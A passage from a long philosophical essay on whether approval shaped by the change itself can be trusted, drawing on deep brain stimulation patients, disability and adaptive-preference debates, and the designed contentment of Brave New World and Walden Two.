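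Severe disability could have distorted the Dutch patient's choice too. When he decided, he was experiencing the immobility directly and only remembering the mania. Just as hungry shoppers tend to buy too much food, a man who can't get out of bed may give too much weight to walking. He also couldn't know how he would feel about the nursing home after a year there. But being bedridden gave him some relevant information, because it showed him what he was trying to avoid. *Manipulation of mental competence* reports that his mood was normal with the stimulation adjusted, so there is no particular reason to suspect depression, although it could distort other patients' answers.

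His doctors could guard against this by turning the current down at agreed intervals, waiting for his judgement to return and asking whether he wants to carry on. Each check would be unpleasant, since he would be bedridden again and would have to face whatever he had done while manic, but his treatment would not depend on a single choice made on a desperate day.

Philosophers have also disagreed about why he chose as he did. Kraemer's *Authenticity or autonomy?* (2013), which Richter discusses, suggests that he may have felt more like himself when stimulated, and that life without stimulation may have seemed alien to him. Richter objects that this is speculation without testimony from the patient. A simpler explanation is that he wanted to be able to move and accepted the mania that came with it. If so, he approved of the whole arrangement without thinking mania was good, rather like the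 committed patients who approved of their treatment but not of being committed.

### A patient who wanted to be happier

The Dutch patient's mania was a side effect, but *How happy is too happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) describes another patient who wanted the effect on his mood. He had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. As his neurologist raised the voltage in testing, he felt happier, until the euphoria became too strong. They agreed on a moderate setting. The next day he asked the neurologist to turn it up because he wanted to feel a little happier. The neurologist refused, and the patient accepted this after they talked about the risks.

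Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* asks whether the doctor or the patient should decide how happy a patient is. The patient has a strong case, since it is his mood, he had tried the settings, and he was not euphoric when he asked. But the moderate setting was already affecting him, and switching the device off would probably have brought back his anxiety and compulsions. Neither he nor his doctor could consult a version of him who was both healthy and free of stimulation.

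Synofzik and colleagues find no convincing objection in principle to using stimulation to make people happier, but they oppose it for now because there is little evidence of benefit, the possible harm is severe and the treatment is expensive. They also recommend examining how the happiness affects different parts of the individual's life. This is a better check than asking whether he likes it. Someone who feels marvellous at 4 volts will probably say that his life is going well, but his wife can report whether he still listens to her, and his bank statements can show whether he is in debt.

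Another patient, a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder, was very happy with her stimulation even though it had not reduced her symptoms. The treatment may have given her something that symptom scales don't measure, or it may have lifted her mood, and with it her opinion of the treatment. Seeing friends again or going back to work would support the first explanation. The second would be more likely if nothing in her life had changed except how she felt about it, though feeling better is also worth something.

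Doctors have more control over brain stimulation than over most treatments. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert point out that a patient can stop taking a drug or ignore a psychotherapist's advice, but most people with a stimulator depend on a doctor to change the settings. So the doctor has to judge the patient's request, and the doctor's own idea of a normal mood may influence the decision.

### How often does stimulation change people?

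Much of the philosophical debate started from patients who disliked the change. Richter quotes people with Parkinson's disease who said after treatment, "I feel like a robot" and "I feel like an electric doll." These complaints show that stimulation doesn't always make people approve of it.

Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert think that a change in someone's identity is not wrong in itself, since divorce or the death of a partner can also force people to revise how they understand themselves. They think the important question is whether the patient experiences the change as disruptive or liberating. This test works for the patients who felt like robots, but a manic person may well feel liberated while he spends his savings. His judgement is more convincing if he still holds it after the effects of the stimulation have worn off.

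Critics argue that the evidence for personality change is thin and that the literature relies too heavily on a few dramatic cases. Richter reports that Bluhm and colleagues criticise philosophers for concentrating on extreme behaviour and neglecting the more common problems patients have in adjusting. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a review of the psychological and ethical questions, accepts that the treatment may affect mood, personality and identity but calls for firmer evidence and more cautious conclusions. Exaggerated claims could also frighten patients into refusing an operation that would help them.

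The best evidence on behaviour comes from EARLYSTIM, a randomised trial that compared stimulation plus medical treatment with medical treatment alone in people with Parkinson's disease and early movement complications. According to Mednet's *DBS bij patiënten met Parkinson en gedragsproblemen*, a secondary analysis found that stimulation improved patients' neuropsychiatric fluctuations and the behavioural side effects of their medication. So the typical patient may behave more like his old self with a stimulator than without one. The trial was open-label, so patients knew which treatment they were getting, and this could have influenced what they reported. A few patients could still react severely despite the average improvement, especially those whose disease is as advanced as the Dutch patient's.

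Outside established uses, the data are weaker still. *Ethische aandachtspunten bij de verdere ontwikkeling van psychiatrische diepe hersenstimulatie* (2021), an article on psychiatric uses of stimulation, says that small patient numbers make evidence hard to gather and that doctors must assess competence with special care. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert add that researchers may publish only the striking cases, so they support central registers covering every patient. A register would be more useful here if it included reports from relatives, because a patient who has lost insight may say that he hasn't changed.

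Patients could also say before surgery what they would want if their judgement changed. Richter thinks such advance instructions could help in cases like untreatable mania, where the patient can no longer decide. But he thinks it would be too intrusive to remove a device because of an earlier instruction when only the patient's personality has changed. Meier and D'Sa likewise hold that clinicians can't insist on adjusting a competent patient's stimulator. So if a stimulator made a kind man selfish but left him competent, his doctors could offer to lower the stimulation and ask him again, but he could refuse.

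## People who become disabled and value their lives

If a woman who lost the use of her legs in a car crash now calls her life good, nobody can check by giving her back her old body, the way a doctor can turn down a stimulator and ask the patient again. People who have never been disabled often doubt such reports, for much the same reason that the vampires' enthusiasm seemed suspect. They think the crash changed what she wants, so naturally she approves of the life she can still have.

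In the earlier cases, observers mostly risked believing approval too easily, but here they may be more at risk of dismissing it too easily. If a disabled person is right about the value of her life, anyone who explains her answer away is ignoring the person who knows most about it, and doctors or relatives may make decisions for her after dismissing her view.

### How good, and how far people recover

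Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities for *The disability paradox*. Of those with moderate or serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders would think their daily lives undesirable. According to *The silver linings of Parkinson's disease*, those who answered positively seemed to draw on abilities they had kept, new ways of coping and being an inspiration to others. Those who answered negatively often mentioned pain and fatigue.

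The study aimed to explain the high ratings, so 54.3% is a poor estimate for disabled people in general. Other figures vary a good deal. Gill (1999) reports in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* that 86% of people with paralysis from high spinal injuries rated their quality of life as average or better. But "average" is a lower standard than "good", and Not Dead Yet, the group that compiled the fact sheet, campaigns against assisted suicide. In *Quality of life and subjective well-being comparison*, which covers people with spinal cord injuries in China, the most common answer about life satisfaction was "slightly dissatisfied".

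Panel surveys can show how much a disability changed people's satisfaction, which a single survey can't, because they follow the same people year after year, including some who later become disabled. In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas published an analysis of two national panels. The larger group included 679 people who became disabled, with answers covering an average of about seven years before the disability and seven after. In his summary, quoted in the blog post *Bumps on the Treadmill*, he reports moderate to large drops in satisfaction and very little sign of recovery. People certified as 100% disabled scored 1.2 standard deviations below their own earlier level. If satisfaction followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would put an average person below almost nine in ten of the population.

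Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, analysed British data that Lucas had also used, but with a different statistical method, and estimated that people recovered roughly 30% to 50% of the satisfaction they had lost. The Incidental Economist's *Adaptation to disability* explains that the higher figure is for people who could still do most everyday things, such as cooking and dressing, and the lower one is for the severely disabled. Someone whose satisfaction first fell from 5 to 4 on a seven-point scale would climb back to about 4.5 if the disability was moderate and 4.3 if it was severe. Oswald and Powdthavee call their figures illustrative, and that caution seems justified because their results differ so much from Lucas's. Neither analysis found full recovery on average. Poole (2022), in a doctoral thesis using British data from 2009 to 2018, found that the severity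 of a disability affected the change in satisfaction more than any other factor.

These losses are compatible with Albrecht and Devlieger's result. Someone whose life was excellent before a stroke may find it good afterwards, and would count towards both the 54.3% and the average fall. Lucas himself says that people with paraplegia and other disabilities are usually not miserable.

The recovery may also be partly an illusion. After five years in a wheelchair, a man might give a 6 to a week that he would once have given a 4, because his idea of a good week has changed. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, a 2021 paper, argues that panel studies may overestimate adaptation for this reason. But research discussed in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* suggests that such shifts can't be the main reason patients rate their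 lives higher than healthy people expect. Healthy people also misjudge what being disabled would be like, because they think mainly about what would be different and forget how much of life would stay the same.

People may also be answering a different question from the one researchers had in mind. *A Matter of Taste?* is a study of people with ALS, a disease that causes gradual paralysis, who live with a feeding tube. When interviewers asked about quality of life, participants described the good things they still enjoyed and did not compare their lives with how they had been before. Such answers may be truthful without being evidence that illness left them no worse off.

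### Sour grapes

The account of adaptive preferences that Howard used against the clown's father comes from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). For Elster, the fox turns against the grapes without noticing, which spares him the frustration of wanting what he can't have. A Stoic, by contrast, deliberately trains himself to want less. Elster was criticising utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's existing preferences, because on their view fencing off the vineyard would not make the fox worse off.

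Elster's account is about how a preference arose, so we can't use it to determine whether the grapes were sour. A fox who talks himself into believing they were might happen to be right.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposes judging the result by a list of central capabilities, such as good health, free movement and the use of the senses, that everyone should have a real opportunity to exercise. One of her examples is Jayamma, an Indian woman who carried bricks for less pay than men received and didn't seem to think this was wrong. Her acceptance doesn't justify paying her less. On this approach, which Nussbaum shares with the economist Amartya Sen, a preference is adaptive if limited options caused it and what the person prefers is worse than what she could have had.

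Many disabled people seem to fit this description. A blind woman lacks a sense, and a man who can't walk has fewer ways to get around. If they say they are happy as they are, a follower of Nussbaum might treat them as Nussbaum treats Jayamma.

### Barnes's reply

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes rejects this in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) and in her book *The Minority Body* (2016). She defends the "mere-difference" view that a physical disability doesn't by itself make someone's life better or worse. In her *Precis of The Minority Body*, she accepts that disabilities can cause harm, some of which would remain even in a much more inclusive society. In her view, being disabled is bad for some people and good for others, depending on what else is in their lives.

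According to a review of *The Minority Body* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Barnes makes three objections to calling disabled people's testimony adaptive. First, a preference isn't defective just because someone formed it by adjusting to limits. Men can't become pregnant, give birth or breastfeed, yet nobody explains away a man's contentment as an adjustment to his limited options. Second, Nussbaum's test requires that the person's situation be worse, but whether disability is worse is what Barnes and her critics disagree about. Third, she thinks that dismissing the testimony is often what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives a speaker less credit because of prejudice against her group. Barnes points out that most people in the 1950s thought it was common sense that being gay was worse than being straight.

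*Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, a review of research, shows what this discounting can look like, although Barnes's book covers only physical disabilities. The adults rated their own quality of life higher than other people rated it for them. The review suggests that the adults may have little to compare their lives with, whereas their caregivers have much broader experience. That may be so, but the caregivers have never lived with Down syndrome, and the review could equally have used that gap to explain their lower ratings.

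Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ..." Reasoning?*, is sympathetic to Barnes but thinks her first two objections prove less than she hopes. Sceptics can reply that they apply the idea of adaptive preferences only where they independently believe that someone is badly off. They don't think being gay or male is a disadvantage, so they aren't committed to explaining away a gay man's happiness. Marsh also gives the example of a hermit who says that having no wish or capacity for relationships is just another way of living. Most people don't believe him, though he too could point out that majorities have often been wrong about minorities.

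The reviewers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews add that the objection about assuming what is in dispute applies to both sides. If nobody may assume that disabled people's preferences are adaptive, then perhaps nobody may assume that they aren't, and the testimony is no use to either side. This would follow if we could assess testimony only by first deciding whether the speaker was badly off. But we can also look at how the answers vary and what they vary with, which requires no prior opinion about disability.

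Barnes's point about selectiveness is stronger, and Marsh develops it into his own argument. The psychological processes that help people adjust to paralysis also help everyone else adjust to ageing, dull jobs and disappointing marriages. Roughly 80% of people are biased towards optimism. If adaptation is enough to discredit a disabled woman's judgement that her life is good, the sceptic should also doubt his judgement about his own life. Marsh calls it selectively sceptical to question only hers.

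Jayamma's case loses some of its force once we distinguish what is good for a person from what she is owed. The philosopher Jessica Begon points out that a preference can be a bad guide to what a person is owed without being a bad guide to what is good for her. A man who is happy using a wheelchair may be right that his life is going well, but the town council still owes him a ramp. His happiness doesn't excuse officials from building one, and they can accept this without calling him irrational.

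### A deaf baby called Stevie

Harman argues against relying on later gladness without accusing anyone of fooling themselves. She imagines parents whose baby, Stevie, is deaf. A cochlear implant would let him understand speech and learn to talk, though he would never hear quite as well as other people. His parents would rather not put a baby through surgery. They also have deaf friends, and deafness has helped shape these friends' friendships, interests and characters. Neither the friends nor their parents wish the friends had been cured as babies. So Stevie's parents reason that if they leave him deaf they will be glad they did, and conclude that they should.

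Stevie's parents are probably right that they would be glad not to have given him an implant, and Harman thinks their gladness would be reasonable. By the time Stevie is twenty, they will love a particular young man whose deafness has helped make him who he is. They might even admit that his life would have gone better with an implant and still not want to exchange him for the different son they would have had.

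They go wrong by acting on that preference twenty years early. Harman compares preferences with beliefs. If you know that tomorrow, with no loss of information or judgement, you will reasonably believe that a train leaves at six, you should believe it now, because the timetable is the same on both days. Some philosophers think a similar rule holds for preferences. Harman calls this rule Reflection for Desires and argues that it is false, because what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves, which changes. Nobody yet loves the deaf adult Stevie may become, so love for that adult can't justify leaving a baby deaf.

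Harman applies this to an argument she attributes to some deaf advocates. A deaf woman is glad that nobody cured her and reasonably says that others should be glad too. She concludes that everyone should have wanted her to be left uncured when she was a baby, and that nobody should cure deaf babies now. The mistake is to infer what was reasonable then from what is reasonable now. Harman thinks many advocates assume that their gladness makes sense only if deafness was best for them, so they hear any defence of cochlear implants as an insult. She thinks people can value deaf adults as they are and still choose an implant for a baby.

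This is kinder than calling the woman's preference sour grapes, but it proves less. Like the fourteen-year-old who is considering having a child, Stevie's parents would be glad either way, so Harman needs a separate reason to think that he would be better off with an implant. She argues that deafness limits a life in important ways and that the rewards of deaf culture don't make up for it, though she admits this is controversial. She doesn't think parents should remove every burdensome trait they can, and would not want them to change a child's race or sexual orientation. She suggests that the burdens of those traits come almost wholly from prejudice, whereas most of the burdens of deafness don't. Someone who grew up signing among deaf friends might weigh the losses and rewards differently, and Harman's point about gladness can't settle whether that person or Harman is right.

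Barnes would also object to the description of what disabled people are glad about. In passages quoted by Kazez (2016), she insists that they don't just value who they are as people: "They are claiming to value disability." They go on pride marches, make art about disability and, in at least one case she describes, reject the idea of a cure. Harman's account explains why a deaf man wouldn't want to have been somebody else, but explains less well why he would celebrate deafness. Harman could answer that people become attached to traits as well as to other people. Someone can love her home town, fly its flag and refuse to move even if it is no better a place to grow up than the next town.

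Attachment works a little differently for people who become disabled as adults. A woman paralysed in a crash at forty remembers who she was before, so she is less likely than Stevie to think of her unaltered counterpart as a stranger. But she may have met her husband on the rehabilitation ward. If she is glad of everything that led her to him, including the crash, that is mostly because she values her marriage, so her gladness is very little evidence about paralysis itself.

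### Which answers deserve belief

Gladness about the past is therefore weak evidence, but disabled people tell researchers much more than whether they are glad. Their answers vary in ways that make sense. Many of the people Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed did not rate their lives as good, and pain and fatigue were common among those who did not. In the British panel data, people with more severe disabilities recovered less. So disabled people's approval, unlike the vampires', seems to depend on how their lives have gone. These studies probably miss people who were too ill or too unhappy to be interviewed, so the true range of answers may be wider.

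Anyone who uses this variety to defend disabled people's testimony must also believe the negative testimony. Marsh quotes the philosopher Eric Steinhart, who writes mainly about depression but also has osteoarthritis, and who says that his disabilities wouldn't be good "in any sense" even if all the stigma disappeared. In a survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, 58% said they wouldn't want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. The paper's title nonetheless includes the words "happy majority". The two findings may not conflict, since someone can be content today and still not want to be revived into a worse condition, but they show how much the answers depend on the question.

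Barnes can accept these reports, since she holds only that disability is neutral in itself. But they count against the broader claim that disabled people in general are no worse off. Marsh points out that even if only 5% or 10% of disabled people strongly disliked the physical facts of their disability, this could lower the group's average well-being.

Complaints can also make someone's approval more believable. Marsh quotes Ellen Painter Dollar, who has a disorder that makes her bones break easily. She says she hates her disability but not her life, and that no amount of wisdom or love that comes from it makes the disorder good. If adjustment had raised her opinion of everything, she would probably think better of the disorder too. Her answer resembles those of committed patients who thought they had needed to be in hospital but resented being forced to go.

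It also matters what people have stopped complaining about. In The Dish's *Disabled But Not Despairing* (2014), the sociologist Tom Shakespeare distinguishes several processes that usually go under one name. A paralysed man adapts when he wheels himself to places where he used to walk. He copes when he comes to think half a mile is a decent outing, though he once wanted to go ten. He accommodates when he learns to value other things instead. Friends can confirm that he has adapted by seeing that he gets to those places. Coping is closest to the fox who decides the grapes are sour, because the man has lowered his standard to fit what he can do. Accommodation is harder to judge, but people without disabilities do it too. When they give up football at fifty and discover gardening, their friends rarely suspect them of deceiving themselves.

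A disabled man who still complains about the broken lift at the station hasn't lowered his expectations about getting around, which is a reason to believe him when he says he gets around well enough. This evidence isn't conclusive. Bloom's vampire also missed the sun, and a clever manipulator could leave people with a few small grievances to make them convincing.

People who became disabled as adults can also compare both lives, as Mill wanted his competent judges to do. Marsh shows how much this matters by imagining Anita, a deaf woman who says she is happy and values being deaf. He thinks we should believe her, because she knows what she values. But if she adds that she would have been no happier as a hearing person, she is guessing about a life she has never had, just as Marsh would be guessing if he claimed he would have been less happy as a lawyer in Australia. Her claim would have much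 more weight if she had once been able to hear. If she said that deaf people in general are as well off as hearing people, her own experience would hardly help, and she would need data about many people.

The vampires had lived both lives too, so having experienced both doesn't make people's approval reliable unless they could also have said the change was bad for them. Newly disabled people meet this condition better than the vampires do. Panel surveys record what people said at the time, so researchers don't have to rely on anyone's memory of being able to walk. These surveys are evidence against the claim that people usually lose nothing by becoming disabled, but researchers can't tell from them how much of the loss comes from the body and how much from employers, inaccessible buildings and other people's pity.

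Some of the loss may come from the change itself. The reviewers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews think these transition losses can be substantial, and that they would make the average disabled person worse off even in a society without prejudice. Emigrating can also bring losses, even when the new country is as good as the old one. The harm done by the change also helps to answer the fear that believing disabled people would require us to let the clown's father break his son's legs. Barnes argues that her view has no such general consequence. The son may be right that a clown's life is a good one, but his father still put him through injury and pain as a child, without his agreement.

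Someone born deaf never had to adjust to losing her hearing and remembers no loss. She has no earlier self whose opinion could count against hers, and it is odd to say that her approval is the product of a change when nobody changed her. She grew up as she is, like the hearing people who doubt her, and most of them know as little about being deaf as she does about hearing.

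## People designed from the start to like their lives

A designer who could choose both the abilities and the tastes of people not yet born could make them content with almost any life, and they would have no earlier selves who could have objected. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), a state produces nearly all its citizens this way. The woman who was born deaf is a different case, because nobody chose her deafness or arranged for her to be happy with it.

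### Making an Epsilon

The novel opens in a London factory for human beings, about six centuries after Henry Ford's first Model T. The state has five castes, from Alphas, who do the intellectual work, down to Epsilons, who do the simplest labour. Officials calculate how many people of each kind the state will need, and technicians fertilise the eggs and grow the embryos in bottles. They leave Alpha and Beta eggs whole, but make each Gamma, Delta or Epsilon egg divide into as many as 96 identical twins. For the lower castes, a mechanic also slows the pump that circulates the embryo's artificial blood. The resulting shortage of oxygen stunts the brain first and then the skeleton.

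The staff shape what people will like as well as what they can do. Embryos meant for work in the tropics pass through hot and cool tunnels and receive hard X-rays in the cool ones, so they come out with a horror of cold. The director tells his students that the secret of happiness and virtue is "liking what you've got to do".

Nurses put picture books and roses in front of eight-month-old Delta babies, then set off sirens and give them electric shocks as they reach out. After 200 lessons, the babies will hate books and flowers for life. The state makes them hate books so that they won't waste time reading or come across unsettling ideas, but its reason for the flowers is economic. It used to teach the lower castes to love nature so that they would pay for transport to the countryside. But looking at primroses costs nothing, so it now teaches them to hate the countryside and love country sports,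 which require transport and equipment. Deltas taught to love nature and Deltas taught to hate it would probably both have said that they were happy with their tastes.

Older children hear lessons while they sleep. A voice tells young Betas that Alphas work too hard, that Epsilons are too stupid to read, and that they themselves are glad to be Betas. They hear this 120 times a night, three nights a week, for thirty months, or about 47,000 times in all.

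The adults do say they are glad. Lenina, who works at the factory, tells her lover Henry that she's glad she isn't an Epsilon. Henry replies that if she were one, her conditioning would have made her just as thankful not to be a Beta or an Alpha. He understands that conditioning produced her gladness and his own, and this doesn't trouble him. They then agree that everybody is happy now, a sentence they heard 150 times a night for twelve years.

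The state can make people glad to belong to any caste and to have any set of tastes, so a citizen's gladness is no evidence that the state chose well. The few people who don't fit in are mostly Alphas, such as Helmholtz, a slogan writer who feels he has something more important to say. The state sends them to remote islands, so a visitor to London would rarely meet one.

### Mond and the Savage

The main critic of this society is John, whom Londoners call the Savage. He grew up on a reservation in New Mexico with the rituals of the pueblo and the works of Shakespeare. In a London hospital he asks a crowd of Deltas whether they like being slaves, then throws their ration of soma, a drug that makes people happy, out of the window. They don't understand the question, but they attack him for throwing away the drug. So they can object, but only to losing what the state has taught them to want.

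The police take him to Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe, who has read the books he bans. Mond says people now get what they want and never want what they can't get. He thinks the lower castes, who are eight-ninths of the population, are happier than the ninth above them. An Epsilon likes work that would be a sacrifice for an Alpha.

Mond also cites two experiments. The Controllers once settled 22,000 Alphas on Cyprus and left them to run the island. Everyone schemed to avoid the menial jobs, and within six years a civil war had killed 19,000 of them. The survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. When the state cut the working day in Ireland to four hours, people became restless and took more soma.

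Huxley invented these results, and even within the story they prove less than Mond thinks. The state had conditioned the Alphas on Cyprus to expect Alpha work. It teaches people to hate solitude and the lowest castes to hate books and flowers, so it isn't surprising that more free time made the Irish miserable. The experiments suggest that changing one part of the design makes designed people unhappy, but they don't show how anyone would have lived if they had never been designed.

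The Savage says that when a man spends his time on sex, chewing gum and films, his pleasures may have degraded him. Mond asks what position they degraded him from. The man is a perfect citizen by the state's standards, and Mond says you can't play one game by the rules of another. When the Savage answers with a line from Shakespeare, that a thing's value lies partly in the thing itself and not only in the person who prizes it, Mond says he is going rather far.

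But Mond has already gone nearly as far himself. He agrees that *Othello* is better than the films his citizens enjoy, and says such art had to be sacrificed for stability. If their enjoyment were the only measure of value, losing *Othello* would not matter, because none of them would enjoy it. Mond also gave up his own scientific research to become a Controller, and he sometimes regrets it. He says he serves other people's happiness, not his own.

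The Savage ends by claiming the right to be unhappy, in the line that Paul quotes, and accepts Mond's list of what comes with it, including cancer, hunger and old age. This explains why he would refuse to live as a Londoner, but it is a poor argument for making a Delta unhappy, since the Delta hasn't claimed that right and wouldn't understand it.

### Skinner's better-behaved version

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner thought that designing people to be content could be good. His novel *Walden Two* (1948) describes a rural community of about a thousand people, whose founder, Frazier, shows visitors around. The community raises its children together and trains them in small steps to bear frustration. A young child gets a lollipop dusted with sugar, so that any lick will show, and may eat it later if he hasn't licked it. Older children come home hungry from a long walk and have to stand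 in front of their soup for five minutes before eating. Adults work for about four hours a day and have the rest for music, study and friends.

Frazier admits that he controls people. He argues that something shapes every child anyway, whether a parent's temper, a church or an advertiser, and that leaving this to chance is no kinder than doing it carefully. Because the community relies on rewards and avoids threats, its members do what they want to do and feel free. When Castle, a visiting philosopher, accuses him of despotism, Frazier replies that the community's leaders cannot force anyone to stay.

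The children in Skinner's community keep all their abilities and probably gain some self-control, and adults can read what they like and are free to leave. Their approval is therefore better evidence than an Epsilon's, because they could come to disapprove. But members are not allowed to argue about the community's rules with one another and must take any objection to the managers, so someone with doubts might never learn that her neighbours share them.

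Frazier and Frankfurt are right that everyone is shaped by outside influences, but that doesn't mean a deliberate designer will do better than chance. Many conflicting influences are at least unlikely to produce the same mistake in every child, and they leave some adults who can recognise it. Skinner also invented his happy outcome, just as Huxley invented the civil war on Cyprus, so neither is evidence of what would really happen.

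### A programme that cannot be answered back

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (2003), in *The Future of Human Nature*, is concerned mainly with parents who choose their children's genes, rather than with states. Defenders of this "liberal eugenics" compare it to paying for tutors or summer camps, which parents are free to do. Habermas thinks the comparison fails because children can respond to their upbringing. A child pushed towards music can later ask why, argue with the parents or give up the violin. Psychoanalysis may undo even neurotic habits formed in childhood. Habermas calls a genetic programme "a mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact", because the parents made their demand before there was anyone to reply.

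He expects this to harm the child in two ways. She may stop seeing herself as the only author of her life, since somebody else shaped part of it. She can also never be her designer's equal, because she can't design him in return. Children normally outgrow their dependence on their parents, but this dependence would be permanent.

Habermas makes an exception for preventing extreme suffering. Almost everyone wants to avoid such suffering, so a doctor may presume that the future person would consent. Habermas doesn't extend the presumption to improvements. A brilliant memory can be a burden to someone with things they want to forget, and high intelligence may bring envy or restless ambition.

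Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy, among others, asked Habermas why it should matter whether a child's genes came from a designer or from chance, when she chose neither. Habermas answers that a designer is responsible for his choice in a way that chance is not. A daughter with a gift for mathematics could ask her parents why they hadn't made her musical. The distinction is fair, but it weakens his claim that the programme is unanswerable, because she can answer the people who chose it, even if she can't change the result.

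Some kinds of upbringing can't be undone either. Parents may drill a small child at tennis, long before she can accept or refuse, and so settle much of her later life. Habermas accepts this example and says that if such training really is irreversible, it is open to the same criticism. So his objection is to irreversible influence that gives the child no part in the exchange, whether through genes or training. The sirens and the sleep lessons clearly fit this description. The director says moral education should never be rational, and the electric shocks give the Deltas no chance to argue.

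Metapsychology's review of *The Future of Human Nature* suggests that Habermas's argument may rest on a misunderstanding of how the genome shapes an organism. Genes don't fix preferences, so a girl whose parents selected her for musical talent may still hate practising. Habermas replies that he isn't assuming that genes determine a life. He thinks the harm comes when she learns that someone chose her genes, because this could change how she sees her own body and choices.

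That makes Habermas's argument depend on a prediction about how designed people would feel, and he concedes that they might get used to the idea and not mind. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher points out that test-tube babies have grown up without others refusing to treat them as equals. Habermas says that his concern is instead how the person regards herself, but he offers no evidence about that either. Henry knows exactly how the state made him and thinks no less of himself for it. McConnell (2010), in *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship*, argues that the objections of Habermas and two earlier critics, C. S. Lewis and Paul Ramsey, resonate with many people but fail.

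The most awkward reply for Habermas is that a child designed to be content has no complaint. He accepts that a child who adopts her parents' aims as her own won't feel alienated from herself, but objects that nobody can be sure she will adopt them. The World State in *Brave New World* can be almost sure that its citizens will adopt its aims, so his objection applies less as the design becomes more thorough.

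He answers this in his response to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. He argues that if a programme fixed a person's whole identity, like the making of a golem (a clay creature in Jewish legend), she couldn't criticise it herself, but other people could do so for her. This seems right, since it would be odd if a designer could escape blame by removing his victim's ability to blame him. But outsiders still need a reason to object on her behalf, and they can't say that she feels like someone else's project, because she doesn't.

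### Consent from people who do not exist

Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that we shouldn't judge genetic engineering by whether the future person consents. Nobody can ask a person who doesn't exist, so it makes no sense to say she has refused or failed to consent. He also rejects consent given afterwards, for reasons like those Van De Veer and Kasachkoff gave about patients. If the absence of consent were a reason against genetic engineering, it would also be a reason against preventing a devastating inherited illness such as Tay-Sachs disease, which is absurd.

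Gunderson argues that a lack of consent doesn't rule out justification, because the right to refuse treatment belongs to people who are in some sense able to consent. Doctors don't wrong a small child by treating him without his consent. Gunderson also doesn't think we can work out what future people would agree to. A doctor can guess what an unconscious adult would want by looking at the life he has led or at what most people around him want, but nobody has this information about people several generations away. The philosopher Fritz Allhoff suggests presuming consent to things that are useful whatever one values, such as intelligence. Gunderson objects that we can always imagine someone whose values would lead her to reject them.

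The World State's officials in *Brave New World* know what the next batch of Deltas will value, because they choose it. They could presume the Deltas' consent with complete confidence, and every Delta would later confirm it. But the accuracy of that presumption would not justify the design, since the officials could have secured the same approval for any other.

A second difficulty is finding anyone who would be better off without the design. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so a choice that leads a different pair to meet produces a different person. If that person's life is worth living, she can't say that the choice made her worse off, because without it she would never have existed. The child that Harman's fourteen-year-old is thinking of having would be in this position.

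The factory's workers make both kinds of choice. When technicians select and divide an egg, they help determine who will exist, and an Epsilon can't complain that he didn't come from an Alpha's egg. But when the mechanic slows the pump, the embryo is already growing. If he had left the pump alone, the same embryo would probably have become a more intelligent man.

The state might reply that it made this embryo only because it needed an Epsilon. In 1982 the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who conceive a child only because a rich man will pay to have him as a slave. Most people think the child has grounds to complain about being enslaved, even though he owes his existence to the deal, and the Epsilon likewise has grounds to complain about the pump.

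### The contented liftman

One of the Epsilons in the novel operates a lift. When it reaches the roof and the sunlight comes in, he blinks and says "Roof!" in a voice of rapture. Then a loudspeaker orders him down to the eighteenth floor, and he sinks back into his usual stupor. Suppose he would truthfully tell anyone who asked that he is happy with his life.

We could still object that the state took away abilities the liftman would otherwise have had. Gunderson proposes judging genetic changes by their effect on moral agency, the ability to notice what matters morally, feel sympathy, give reasons and act on them. A change that helped someone control violent urges would pass this test, and one that deadened empathy would fail. The liftman's design clearly fails, however cheerful he is. The upper castes' design does badly too, since Mond boasts that a few tablets of soma now replace years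 of moral training.

The liftman may still be right that his life is good, as the adults with Down syndrome may be about theirs. The complaint is that the state starved him of oxygen to get a cheap, docile worker. His rapture on the roof suggests that he could have enjoyed much more than his life gives him.

The objection works less well if the state breeds Epsilons from eggs that could never have produced anyone cleverer, because then nobody has lost anything. Parfit suggested comparing the different people who could exist instead. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than others would have had. But this requires a measure of quality of life, and if that measure is contentment, Mond will say that the Epsilons have better lives than the people who could have existed in their place.

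Another objection is to the state's power over the liftman, which doesn't depend on what he feels or on which egg he came from. Habermas quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who warned that genetic planners would make later generations the "defenseless objects" of earlier choices. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. The state did change its mind about flowers. It made Deltas love them and later made Deltas hate them, without consulting the caste either time.

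Power over unborn people can't be wrong in itself, however, since parents who prevent Tay-Sachs disease have it too. It matters that those parents act for the child's sake and that their control over her genes ends with one decision. The liftman's masters made him for their own purposes and still direct him by loudspeaker. If a benevolent designer instead made a race of contented lift operators, gave them the building and died, nobody would be dominating them, but many of us would still think something had gone wrong.

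The philosopher Joel Feinberg offers a possible explanation in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). He thinks children have some rights in trust, which adults must protect until the child is old enough to use them. An infant can't have children, for example, but sterilising her violates a right she would have had as a woman. The London factory does this to about 70% of its female embryos. It also closes nearly every other future to the liftman before he leaves the bottle.

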